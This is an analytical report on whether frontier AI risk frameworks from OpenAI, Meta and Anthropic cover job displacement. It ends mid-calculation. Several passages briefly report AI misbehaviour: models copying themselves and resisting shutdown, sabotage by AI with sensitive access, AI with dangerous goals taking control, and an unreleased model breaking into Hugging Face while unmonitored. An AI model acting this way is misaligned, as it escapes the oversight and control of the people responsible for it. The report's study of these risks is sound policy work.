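# How frontier AI risk frameworks treat job displacement and other socioeconomic harms

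## What frontier AI risk frameworks are and what counts as socioeconomic harm

A frontier AI risk framework is a published document that sets out which severe risks from the most capable AI models an organisation manages, the thresholds at which it acts, and the measures it takes. Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Most frameworks come from the companies that train these models, though governments and university researchers have written some too. The company frameworks focus on a few catastrophes, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that act against human intentions. AI may also cause socioeconomic harms, such as job losses, lower pay and the concentration of wealth. Whether a framework covers these harms depends on its purpose.

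### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

Frontier AI risk frameworks date from late 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, published a first version of its Preparedness Framework, and the research organisation METR published a primer on policies of this type. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's account of this history. The Forum's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the paper, many developers already had general policies for a broad range of AI risks, and they deliberately kept the new documents narrow, as an extra layer of scrutiny for the largest risks.

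In 2023 the UK government asked companies to publish their AI safety policies. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the large American developers alongside Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. In the same release, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

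In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, the companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how the company chose the thresholds, and give examples of intolerable situations. The company would assess how close its models come to the thresholds and describe how it would keep risk below them. If no safeguard could do that, it would not develop or deploy the model.

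A signatory could have set a threshold for unemployment within its pledge, because the commitments concern "severe risks" but do not define "severe" or list the subjects covered. A company may base a threshold on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, so long as somebody can assess whether the model has breached it. The companies also promised, in a separate passage, to prioritize research on "societal risks".

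### How a framework works

Frameworks usually follow six steps, which the example of a biological weapon can illustrate. The developer first names the harm, such as an engineered outbreak that kills thousands of people. It then works out how AI could help cause that harm, which the industry calls threat modelling. This involves identifying who the attacker might be, which parts of the task the attacker cannot do today, and which of those parts an AI model could do instead. Analysts may work backwards from the catastrophe or forwards from a model's abilities, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both.

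Next the developer sets a threshold. In Meta's framework, for instance, "PhD level proficiency in biology" is an ability that could make such a scenario possible. The developer then evaluates the model, which means testing whether it has reached that level. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its files against theft. Finally, the developer judges whether the remaining risk is small enough to deploy the model or train it further, and holds the model back if it is not.

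A *risk tolerance* is the level of risk, stated as likelihood and severity, that an organisation or society will not exceed. A *threshold* is a measurable point at which a framework requires a specified action; the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* compares it to the number of hot days that make a heatwave. A *capability threshold* is a threshold for what a model can do, used as a proxy for the risk the model poses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses "risk threshold" for what others call a risk tolerance, and OpenAI once used the same phrase for its capability thresholds.

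Older industries set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares four regulated sectors with AI, Behrens and Özcan note that American nuclear regulators require operators to show that the risk of core damage stays below one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

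An invented example shows how a tolerance differs from a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator decides that no AI model may add more than $10 million a year to the expected losses from cyberattacks on payment networks. A developer estimates that its new model would raise the yearly probability of a $20 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points. The added expected loss is

0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million a year,

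which is twice the tolerance. If safeguards cut the added probability to 0.025 percentage points, the figure falls to $5 million and the developer may go ahead. A capability threshold for the same danger would read quite differently: "the model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a payment network without human help". The model passes or fails that test, and neither the probability nor the $20 billion appears in it. Now suppose that the banks repair their systems, so that the unguarded model would add only 0.01 percentage points. The added expected loss drops to $2 million, comfortably within the tolerance. Yet the model may still pass the same test as before, because its abilities have not changed.

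Multiplying probability by loss also discards information. A guaranteed loss of $20 million a year has the same expected value as a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $20 billion, but few people would treat the two alike. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators who set limits on deaths therefore tend to specify several pairs of frequency and severity rather than a single product of the two.

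Koessler and colleagues advise AI developers against relying on risk tolerances directly for now, because nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably. They recommend that companies state a tolerance, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on those thresholds, which are far easier to test. They also found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was.

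This compromise suits some dangers better than others. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that criteria based on capabilities are a poor fit for risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. Job loss seems to be another such risk. A test can establish that a model drafts contracts as well as a junior lawyer, but not how many law firms will then stop hiring junior lawyers, because that depends on the firms.

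### The kinds of socioeconomic harm

Socioeconomic harm is harm to people's livelihoods or to the distribution of income and economic power. General lists of AI risks routinely include it. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere. Its March 2026 version lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorts most of these risks into seven domains. More than 75% of the documents discuss the "socioeconomic and environmental harm" domain, but that domain also covers environmental damage, failures of governance and races between developers, so a document could count towards the figure without mentioning employment. The database does not record how likely or how severe each risk is.

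The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, instead divides risks by their source: malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic risks". Systemic risks result from the wide use of capable AI across society and the economy, and include effects on the labour market. European Union law uses the same phrase to mean a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, and it is unclear whether this definition covers job loss.

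Job displacement is the loss of a job or a job opening because AI does the work. Lost openings count because a firm can shrink its staff without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners. Displacement differs from exposure, which means only that AI could do or assist with some of a job's tasks. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging economies are exposed, according to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These percentages are not forecasts of unemployment, because an exposed worker may keep the job and get more done.

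Wages can fall without displacement, when people keep their work but earn less for it. In one study that the Report's experts cite, writers on an online freelance platform were earning 5.2% less a month four months after the launch of ChatGPT, while the number of writing jobs had fallen by only 2%. Slattery and colleagues have a related category, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, which covers cases where AI reproduces art, music, writing or code and disrupts the trades that depend on them. Job quality is a separate matter, because a worker may keep their job and salary but end up with worse work, or in what the database describes as an exploitative dependency on the employer.

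AI may increase inequality within a country by shifting income from workers to people who own shares in the firms that build or use it. It may also increase inequality between countries, because those with skilled workforces and good digital infrastructure are likely to gain sooner. According to one estimate in the Report, the effect on growth in advanced economies is more than twice that in low-income ones. Poorer countries have also developed partly by doing service work for richer ones, and cheap automation may remove the reason to send that work abroad. Finally, concentrated economic power means that a few companies or groups control powerful AI systems and the resources that come with them. This could happen even at full employment, so counting lost jobs would not detect it.

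### Job loss compared with an attack

The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework. The model must add to the danger already posed by existing tools. The harm to public safety and security must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible path to it, and the harm must either be able to occur suddenly or be impossible to undo. The Forum finds growing consensus that frameworks should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI. It leaves the list open to additions, and individual companies, including OpenAI and Meta, have written their own criteria for which risks to include.

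Job loss could meet the severity requirement. The Forum counts economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars as large-scale, and a million people who each lost $50,000 in pay would together lose $50 billion. But lost pay is not the same as destroyed wealth, since some of it reappears as profits or lower prices, and it is hard to call it a matter of public safety. The requirement of added danger is harder to meet. If several rival models can do the same bookkeeping, withdrawing one would not save any bookkeeping jobs. Each developer can then correctly claim that its own model adds little harm, even as the total harm keeps growing. The Forum warns of this pattern, which it calls "risk creep".

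Job loss differs most from a biological or cyber attack in its timing and in who is responsible. An attack happens on a particular date and somebody commits a crime to carry it out, so a developer can try to recognise that person and refuse to help. Job loss builds up over months and years through the lawful decisions of many employers, such as not replacing a clerk who retires or cancelling a contract with a translation agency, so there is no malicious user to block. The slow pace leaves more time to respond, but evidence also arrives slowly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that this makes it hard to determine when to respond with policy. The report also observes more generally that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The disruption would probably come faster if AI agents learned within a few years to manage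 long and complex work by themselves.

Job loss also comes with benefits, and money can compensate for part of it. Biological knowledge that helps to develop a drug may also help to make a toxin, but a developer can at least try to refuse harmful requests and serve legitimate ones. With employment, the gain and the harm often come from the same application, because the firm no longer pays anyone for the hours it saves. A safeguard that prevented all displacement would therefore prevent much of the productivity gain as well. A government can tax some of that gain to fund unemployment benefits or retraining, whereas no payment restores the victims of an epidemic. But compensation has limits, and earlier waves of automation caused serious hardship for displaced workers. Real wages later rose strongly for many people, but those who had suffered the hardship were not always still there to benefit.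 A society could reasonably accept some displacement on these terms, so a tolerance for it would have to state how much, over what period, and with what support for displaced workers.

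## OpenAI and Meta: entry criteria that leave out gradual harm

Neither OpenAI nor Meta sets a limit on job loss in its frontier AI risk framework. A risk must meet each company's entry criteria before that company's framework covers it, and neither framework applies those criteria to employment. Mass job displacement would meet some of the criteria but fail others, mainly because it happens slowly and governments can repair part of the damage.

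### The two lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of AI to speed up AI research). A capability belongs there if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI also keeps five "Research Categories" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all the criteria. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to help with nuclear weapons. None of the eight categories concerns employment.

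Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from 7 April 2026, has four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. These resemble OpenAI's criteria, and OpenAI credits Meta's earlier framework in a footnote. Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent, then identifies the abilities that could cause them. The outcomes fall into three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system.

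OpenAI's criteria may soon change. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had found that Astra, a model then in preparation, might have reached the framework's highest level of cyber capability, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it builds, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

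OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its April 2025 criteria. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it still judged the model by the existing thresholds. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning safety documentation for training runs. *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, covers containment, monitoring, misuse and incident response. The two events that prompted the rewrite were both about hacking, so there is little reason to expect the new version to cover employment.

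### Plausible and measurable

Suppose that over five years AI models take over most bookkeeping and routine office work in the United States, and 2.5 million people lose their jobs or are never hired for jobs that would otherwise have existed. This case is invented, but it is specific enough to test the criteria against.

OpenAI considers a risk plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to the severe harm. The office workers' case has such a pathway, in which a model learns to reconcile accounts, software firms sell it to employers, and the employers stop replacing bookkeepers who leave. Meta also requires that it be able to define at least one scenario along the pathway that it can simulate. It could simulate a month of bookkeeping fairly easily, but it would be much harder to simulate the decisions of thousands of employers, or whether small firms would buy more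 bookkeeping once it became cheap.

Yet some of Meta's other scenarios also depend on human decisions. One of its catastrophic outcomes is very large-scale fraud, which depends on how many people fall for the scams and whether criminals can launder the money. To assess it, Meta studies the existing scam trade, looks for the bottlenecks that limit criminals, and tests whether a model could remove them. An analyst could study an accounts department in much the same way to find which tasks still require a person. Job displacement therefore meets OpenAI's version of the criterion and arguably meets Meta's.

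OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable is harder for job displacement to meet. It calls for tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A test of a model's bookkeeping ability would measure only how exposed bookkeeping jobs are to AI, which does not closely track displacement. On a strict reading, job displacement does not meet the requirement.

But both companies already measure models against employees in one occupation. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" threshold includes a superhuman research scientist agent. Meta tests whether a model can independently complete research tasks typical of its senior research engineers. The companies use these thresholds to judge whether AI progress might outrun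 human control, and neither considers what would happen to the research engineers. A similar threshold for bookkeepers or paralegals would be no harder to write, but it would also need an estimate of how many jobs disappear after a model crosses it, which tests of the model alone can't provide.

### Severe: how many lost jobs make hundreds of billions of dollars

In a footnote, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had already used that order of magnitude. Meta gives no figure and defines a catastrophic outcome as one that has "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects".

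OpenAI does not convert its dollar figure into jobs, but a rough calculation is easy. If D is the total damage, w a displaced worker's yearly pay and y the number of years' pay that the worker eventually loses, then

number of workers = D ÷ (w × y).

If each displaced worker earned $60,000 a year and lost 1.4 years' earnings, counting both time without work and any lower pay in later jobs, each would lose $84,000. OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds" of billions of dollars means at least $200 billion, which corresponds to about 2.4 million workers. The 2.5 million office workers would lose $210 billion in total, just above that threshold.

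These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Yearly pay | Years of pay lost | Loss per worker | Workers for $100 billion | Workers for $200 billion | Workers for $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 0.5 | $30,000 | 3.3 million | 6.7 million | 16.7 million |
| $40,000 | 1.4 | $56,000 | 1.8 million | 3.6 million | 8.9 million |
| $60,000 | 1.4 | $84,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million | 6.0 million |
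| $60,000 | 2.8 | $168,000 | 0.6 million | 1.2 million | 3.0 million |
| $100,000 | 2.8 | $280,000 | 0.36 million | 0.71 million | 1.8 million |

At $200 billion, the estimate ranges from about 700,000 to 6.7 million workers. Much of that range comes from how many years of pay each worker loses, which nobody can observe at the time of the layoffs. A bookkeeper who finds an equally good job within six months loses at most half a year's pay, while one who never gets back to the old salary may lose several years' worth. A statistician would need a decade of records to tell the two cases apart.

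The figures above are also gross: they don't subtract the lost pay that goes to others as profits or lower prices. If 70% of it did, the net loss per worker would fall from $84,000 to $25,200, and reaching $200 billion would take about 7.9 million displaced workers. OpenAI does not say whether "economic damage" means the gross or the net loss. Meta's treatment of fraud offers some precedent for using the gross figure. Fraud also moves money from one person to another, yet Meta counts "significant financial loss to individuals or organizations" as part of a catastrophic outcome. Unlike replacing a bookkeeper, fraud is a crime, but that difference concerns blame rather than the size of the loss.

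OpenAI also gives no period over which the damage must occur. Losing 2.5 million jobs in a month would be an emergency, while losing them over twenty years might be barely noticeable amid the normal turnover of a large labour market. With those reservations, mass job displacement can plausibly meet OpenAI's severity criterion. Whether it is "devastating" enough for Meta is a matter of judgement.

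### Net new

A risk is net new if people could not already bring about the same outcome without frontier AI. Automation has displaced workers for two centuries, but mass displacement by frontier AI arguably still meets this criterion because of how both companies qualify it. OpenAI asks whether existing tools could produce the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost", and offers the tools of 2021 as a baseline. The accounting software of 2021 could not have replaced 2.5 million office workers in five years, or not at a price that most small firms would pay.

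The baseline is also a world without any frontier AI, including rival models, so job displacement is not excluded at this stage just because rival models could cause it too.

Competition matters again when a company decides about a particular model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers the risk that other developers' models already pose. If five equally successful models shared the office work in the invented case, each would account for $42 billion of lost pay. That is far below OpenAI's threshold, although the total would exceed it.

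Under Meta's framework of February 2025, the main question was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, by which Meta means being an essential controlling factor in it. Since April 2026, it has mostly been enough that the model would "substantially contribute", or be a material factor. The newer standard fits a harm with many contributors much better. For example, one of five interchangeable bookkeeping models could well be a material factor in mass job loss, though it could never be the essential controlling one. As far as its change log shows, Meta did not make this change with employment in mind.

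### Instantaneous or irremediable

The last criterion does the most to exclude job displacement. In OpenAI's version, the severe harms must be "immediately felt" once the outcome occurs, or inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes risks that meet all five criteria as "a priority for us to prepare in advance". The reasoning is that if a harm builds up slowly and can be put right, a company or a government has time to notice it and respond, so preparation matters less.

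Meta's explanation of its criteria rules out treating gradual job loss as instantaneous. Directly below the criteria, Meta says that some catastrophic harms may not qualify because "they may unfold gradually or be partially remediable". Five years of unfilled vacancies is a gradual harm in the ordinary sense. Without this explanation, one could argue that job loss is instantaneous because a dismissed bookkeeper feels it on the next payday. Taken literally, the criterion concerns only how soon people suffer after the outcome, not how long the outcome took to arrive.

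A gradual harm can still qualify if it is irremediable, since the criterion requires only one of the two. Whether mass job displacement is irremediable depends on what counts as a feasible remedy, which neither company specifies. Unemployment benefits, retraining and public jobs repair some of the damage for some people. If a remedy is feasible whenever a government could pay for it, mass job displacement does not qualify. The answer is much less clear if the government must also be likely to pay for it in full and on time.

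Meta lists a gradual harm, the loss of human oversight capacity, among the "emerging" outcomes that it says warrant investigation. As people come to rely on AI, their skills decay until they cannot effectively review or overrule its decisions. Meta writes that this erosion "can be gradual" and would happen as reliance on AI increases throughout society. The process sounds much like job displacement, and some of the same decisions by employers would drive both. Meta's concern is that intervention may become infeasible when systems malfunction, so this slow harm is included because it may be irreversible.

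### What Meta does with the harms it leaves out

Meta describes the excluded harms as serious and writes that it addresses them through "other safety and integrity processes". It does not name these processes or cite a document about them. The framework mentions a mandatory risk review before new launches and wider governance practices, but does not connect either to employment. In the framework, Meta does not say whether anyone there estimates how many jobs a model might displace, or what would happen if the estimate were high.

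The treatment of the risks that do qualify is far more definite. Meta assigns each frontier model one of three levels before it adds safeguards:

- At "moderate or lower", the model could not substantially contribute to any catastrophic scenario, and Meta may deploy it.
- At "high", deployment could substantially contribute to one, and Meta deploys the model only after it has shown that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
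- At "critical", continued development could itself contribute to a catastrophe, or deployment would uniquely enable one and no safeguard would suffice in the planned setting. Development may continue only if the catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels.

The version of February 2025 was stricter in its wording. Its instruction for critical risk was "Stop", and for high risk "Do not release".

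Some of the tests behind these levels have exact pass marks. For cybersecurity, Meta gives a model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model reaches a 75% success rate in any category of puzzle, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until it has gone through harder tests. A company could set a similar pass mark for bookkeeping, but finding a safeguard would be harder, because a model trained to refuse bookkeeping tasks could not be sold for bookkeeping. To bring the risk of displacement down to moderate, Meta would need some other measure, such as a slower release, and its framework contains none designed for that purpose.

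Meta discusses economic effects only in a section on benefits. It writes that the reason to develop advanced AI is its potential benefit to society, and that it considers benefits alongside risks when deciding how to develop and deploy models. It gives revenue and percentage gains in productivity as examples of benefits one might quantify, but warns that their importance to society remains partly subjective. It also observes that "both risks and benefits emerge gradually", often over different periods.

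Combined with the entry criteria, this makes the assessment lopsided. If an employer saves $900,000 a year by not replacing fifteen bookkeepers paid $60,000 each, the saving can count as a productivity gain in the assessment of benefits, but the lost pay cannot count as a catastrophic risk because the harm unfolds gradually. Meta gives no formula for weighing benefits, and nothing in its framework allows a productivity gain to justify deploying a model that is too dangerous. Meta also notes that final deployment decisions may take account of factors outside the framework, which could include jobs, although the published text does not instruct managers to consider job losses.

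### What OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adds

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly for regulators. It explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

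The financial threshold is much lower here. The risks in scope include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of "property damages or losses", in a single incident. At $84,000 per worker, $1 billion corresponds to about 12,000 displaced workers, and a large employer could lay off that many in one round. But the definition is unlikely to cover them, because "losses" probably means losses of property rather than of wages. The 2.5 million office workers would also lose their jobs through many separate decisions, not in a single incident. The lower threshold therefore doesn't make job displacement more likely to be included, because the single-incident requirement excludes gradual harm, as the word "instantaneous" does in the older criteria.

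OpenAI lists four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The last is the most relevant to socioeconomic harm. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, but removed it in April 2025 because this diffuse social harm did not fit the new definition of severe harm. OpenAI wrote then that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". A year later, it again covered influence operations and threats to democratic processes, in a document written to satisfy legislators and regulators.

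Manipulation returned to OpenAI's framework in a weak form, however. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for cyber offense, weapons and loss of control, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It has not worked out tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It believes that monitoring after deployment may address manipulation better than testing beforehand. The same is probably true of job displacement, which depends on how employers use a model. If OpenAI accepts monitoring as the main safeguard against manipulation, it has little reason to object in principle to monitoring which kinds of work its customers hand over to AI.

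### The arguments for leaving gradual harm out, and the replies

A developer can defend leaving out job loss on the grounds that no single model causes it. Employers make the decisions, interest rates and consumer demand also affect hiring, and a rival can replace any one model. This is a good argument against making one company answerable for the unemployment rate, but a weaker one for leaving the subject out, because rivals create the same difficulty with weapons. OpenAI has a rule for that situation. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The real difference is that a developer loses few customers by refusing to help with nerve agents but would lose a large part of its business by refusing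 office work.

Governments also hold most of the remedies, such as taxes and unemployment benefits. OpenAI used much the same reasoning to remove persuasion from its framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but thought that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He also complained more broadly that the criteria cover only threats that somebody can already name and measure.

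OpenAI evidently does not think that a risk falls outside its framework just because part of the remedy lies with the state. If a model becomes able to help create new biological weapons, the company's planned response includes contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, neither of which it controls. A corresponding duty for employment might be to give labour ministries early notice of which occupations a new model can largely perform. OpenAI does publish proposals for economic policy, but they are separate from the framework, and no threshold triggers them.

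The most practical argument for a short list of dangers is that a company can enforce it, by testing for each one and holding back a model that fails. Constantin reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for about two weeks and put its largest frontier training run on hold. OpenAI also required a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs, which took roughly 20% more computing. A company is unlikely to accept such delays and extra computing for a danger it can only describe vaguely. If a framework also covered every social effect of AI, staff might treat all of its thresholds as aspirations.

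But the same episode shows that a short list does not guarantee enforcement. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Work on job displacement would also mostly need economists, who are not the people securing research environments, so the two efforts may compete for attention less than it first appears. The stronger argument about enforcement is that a job-loss threshold nobody could apply would make the thresholds for weapons look optional too. That is a reason to measure job loss before setting a limit on it, and perhaps to keep any such limit in a separate document.

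The possibility that gradual harm becomes irreversible counts against all three arguments. The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humanity as a whole could lose its influence in this way. Governments and companies now have practical reasons to look after people, because they need them as workers and taxpayers. If AI took over most of that work, people could lose their bargaining power along with their wages, and remedies would become harder to obtain as the harm grew. Such a harm would meet the second half of the final criterion without being sudden. The loss of 2.5 million office jobs falls well short of this, and a functioning democracy could still respond to it. But the argument undermines the assumption that a slow harm always leaves time to act, and Meta has accepted something similar in its concern about human oversight.

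Leaving a harm out of a framework can also leave no one responsible for it. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it said it would continue that work through its published rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning with its products, and its investigations of misuse. It has named no equivalent for job displacement. Even a listed risk can lose its dedicated staff. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in late July 2026 and divided its work on biological and cyber risks among other teams. Those risks still have thresholds, and someone must still report on them before a release.

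Both companies have a separate category for risks that do not fully meet their criteria. OpenAI's Research Categories carry no general ban on deployment, but the company commits to developing a threat model for each, improving how it is measured, and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. Meta's list of emerging outcomes serves a similar purpose. Job displacement is hard to measure, which could keep it off the main lists but also makes it a natural candidate for this kind of research. It is missing from these secondary lists too, and neither company explains why in its framework.

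## Anthropic: a catastrophic-risk policy and a separate economic programme

Anthropic also leaves job displacement out of its frontier AI risk framework. Unlike OpenAI and Meta, it names the research programme that deals with the subject, the Anthropic Economic Index. But the programme has no formal power over Claude models, and nothing in the framework requires Anthropic to delay or restrict a model because of what its economists find.

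### What the policy covers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Zinner's newsletter article of 12 November, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), still treated it as current.

In a footnote, Anthropic explains that by catastrophic risk it generally means the gravest harms that advanced AI could do, and its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It gives no number of deaths or dollars. Unemployment that brought down governments would arguably fit those words, while the loss of 2.5 million office jobs over five years probably would not. The definition matters less in practice than the list of four thresholds at which Anthropic says developers need stronger safeguards:

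- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could stand in for the few leading specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.
- AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
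- AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development, energy, robotics and AI itself.

The policy does not list employment among the harms it covers. The employees mentioned throughout are Anthropic's own staff, who read the unredacted risk assessments, report breaches of the policy, or might misuse a model themselves. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important", and points to its rules for users and its research on societal impacts for other concerns.

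### A threshold for replacing researchers

The fourth threshold concerns the automation of skilled work, so it is easy to read as a warning about jobs. For now Anthropic applies it only to AI research, and there are two ways to meet it. One is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as "within a factor of 5". The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires three things:

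- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate.
- It is plausible that the automation of research explains much of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these amount to a ninefold "effective scaleup". Twice the rate of progress means two normal years' progress in one, so the growth compounds:

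9 × 9 = 81.

The scaleup would therefore have to be about 81-fold, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling the input does not always double progress. In July 2026 Anthropic also said that the threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, however much of the research the tools are doing. Such a case would matter a great deal for employment.

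Anthropic is concerned about threats to international security and rapid shifts in the global balance of power. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the first of the assessments it now publishes every three to six months, adds that AI systems with dangerous goals could use automated research to take control from people. Faster AI research could also bring on many other risks before anyone is prepared for them.

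The threshold would work poorly as a warning of job loss. Under its cost condition, if a researcher costs $400,000 a year, a model that does the same work for $2 million is within a factor of five and counts towards the threshold, but an employer comparing the two on price would keep the researcher. Progress could also double while Anthropic hires more people. And a model that took over most of the country's bookkeeping would fall far short of the threshold if it could not do AI research.

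The planned safeguards have the same focus. Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of how Claude behaves, better internal attempts to break its own safeguards, and published findings subject to outside review. These measures could help to detect theft or a misbehaving model, but none would help a researcher who had lost their job.

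The job-loss reading still has some merit. A model that could replace every researcher at Anthropic could probably do much other skilled office work, which would expose many more occupations to automation. Anthropic also warns that automated research could disrupt the balance of power "both within and between nations". Power within a nation includes economic power, so the policy touches on socioeconomic harm by considering who controls the technology, but it does not consider people's livelihoods.

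As Zinner reports from the filings for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, the company said on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. It also did not think the model was close to replacing its research staff. The announcement was therefore a forecast about the speed of AI progress, not evidence that researchers or anyone else had lost their jobs to AI.

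### Economic effects in the Risk Reports

In the February report, Anthropic counts economic losses when they result from a catastrophe on its list. To show how bad a biological attack could be, it cites estimates of what COVID-19 cost. One, from the International Monetary Fund, is $28 trillion in lost output over 2020–25. Another puts the total harm to the United States at about $16 trillion, including the monetary value of deaths and illness. Lost output therefore helps to make a pandemic a priority, but Anthropic makes no similar calculation for lost wages.

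The report also contains a small study of whether AI could replace workers in one occupation. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could probably become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. None thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. In one set of automated research tests, however, the model scored 0.613; Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the score had been below 0.6.

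Anthropic used the answers to judge how close the model was to automating AI research. An economist would want to know how a 100% gain affects hiring. If each person produces twice as much, the same amount of work requires only half the team, but the whole team is still needed if the work also doubles.

Anthropic mentions jobs directly in an appendix on how it chooses its priorities, where it lists the Economic Index among its work on a wide range of AI risks and describes it as "gathering data on the potential impacts for jobs". It says its policy and Risk Reports concentrate on a few risks to avoid "spreading ourselves thin". In choosing them, it looks for high potential damage combined with high likelihood, a clear role for AI beyond that of other technologies, and scenarios that stand up to comparison with history. It also considers whether there would be early warning, since prevention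 matters more when there is none.

These criteria do not exclude gradual harm outright. Early warning is only one factor to weigh, and a footnote explains that Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage, the sum of each possible harm's probability times its size. A calculation with invented probabilities shows that job displacement could do well on this measure. A 0.1% chance of another pandemic costing the United States $16 trillion gives

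0.001 × $16 trillion = $16 billion.

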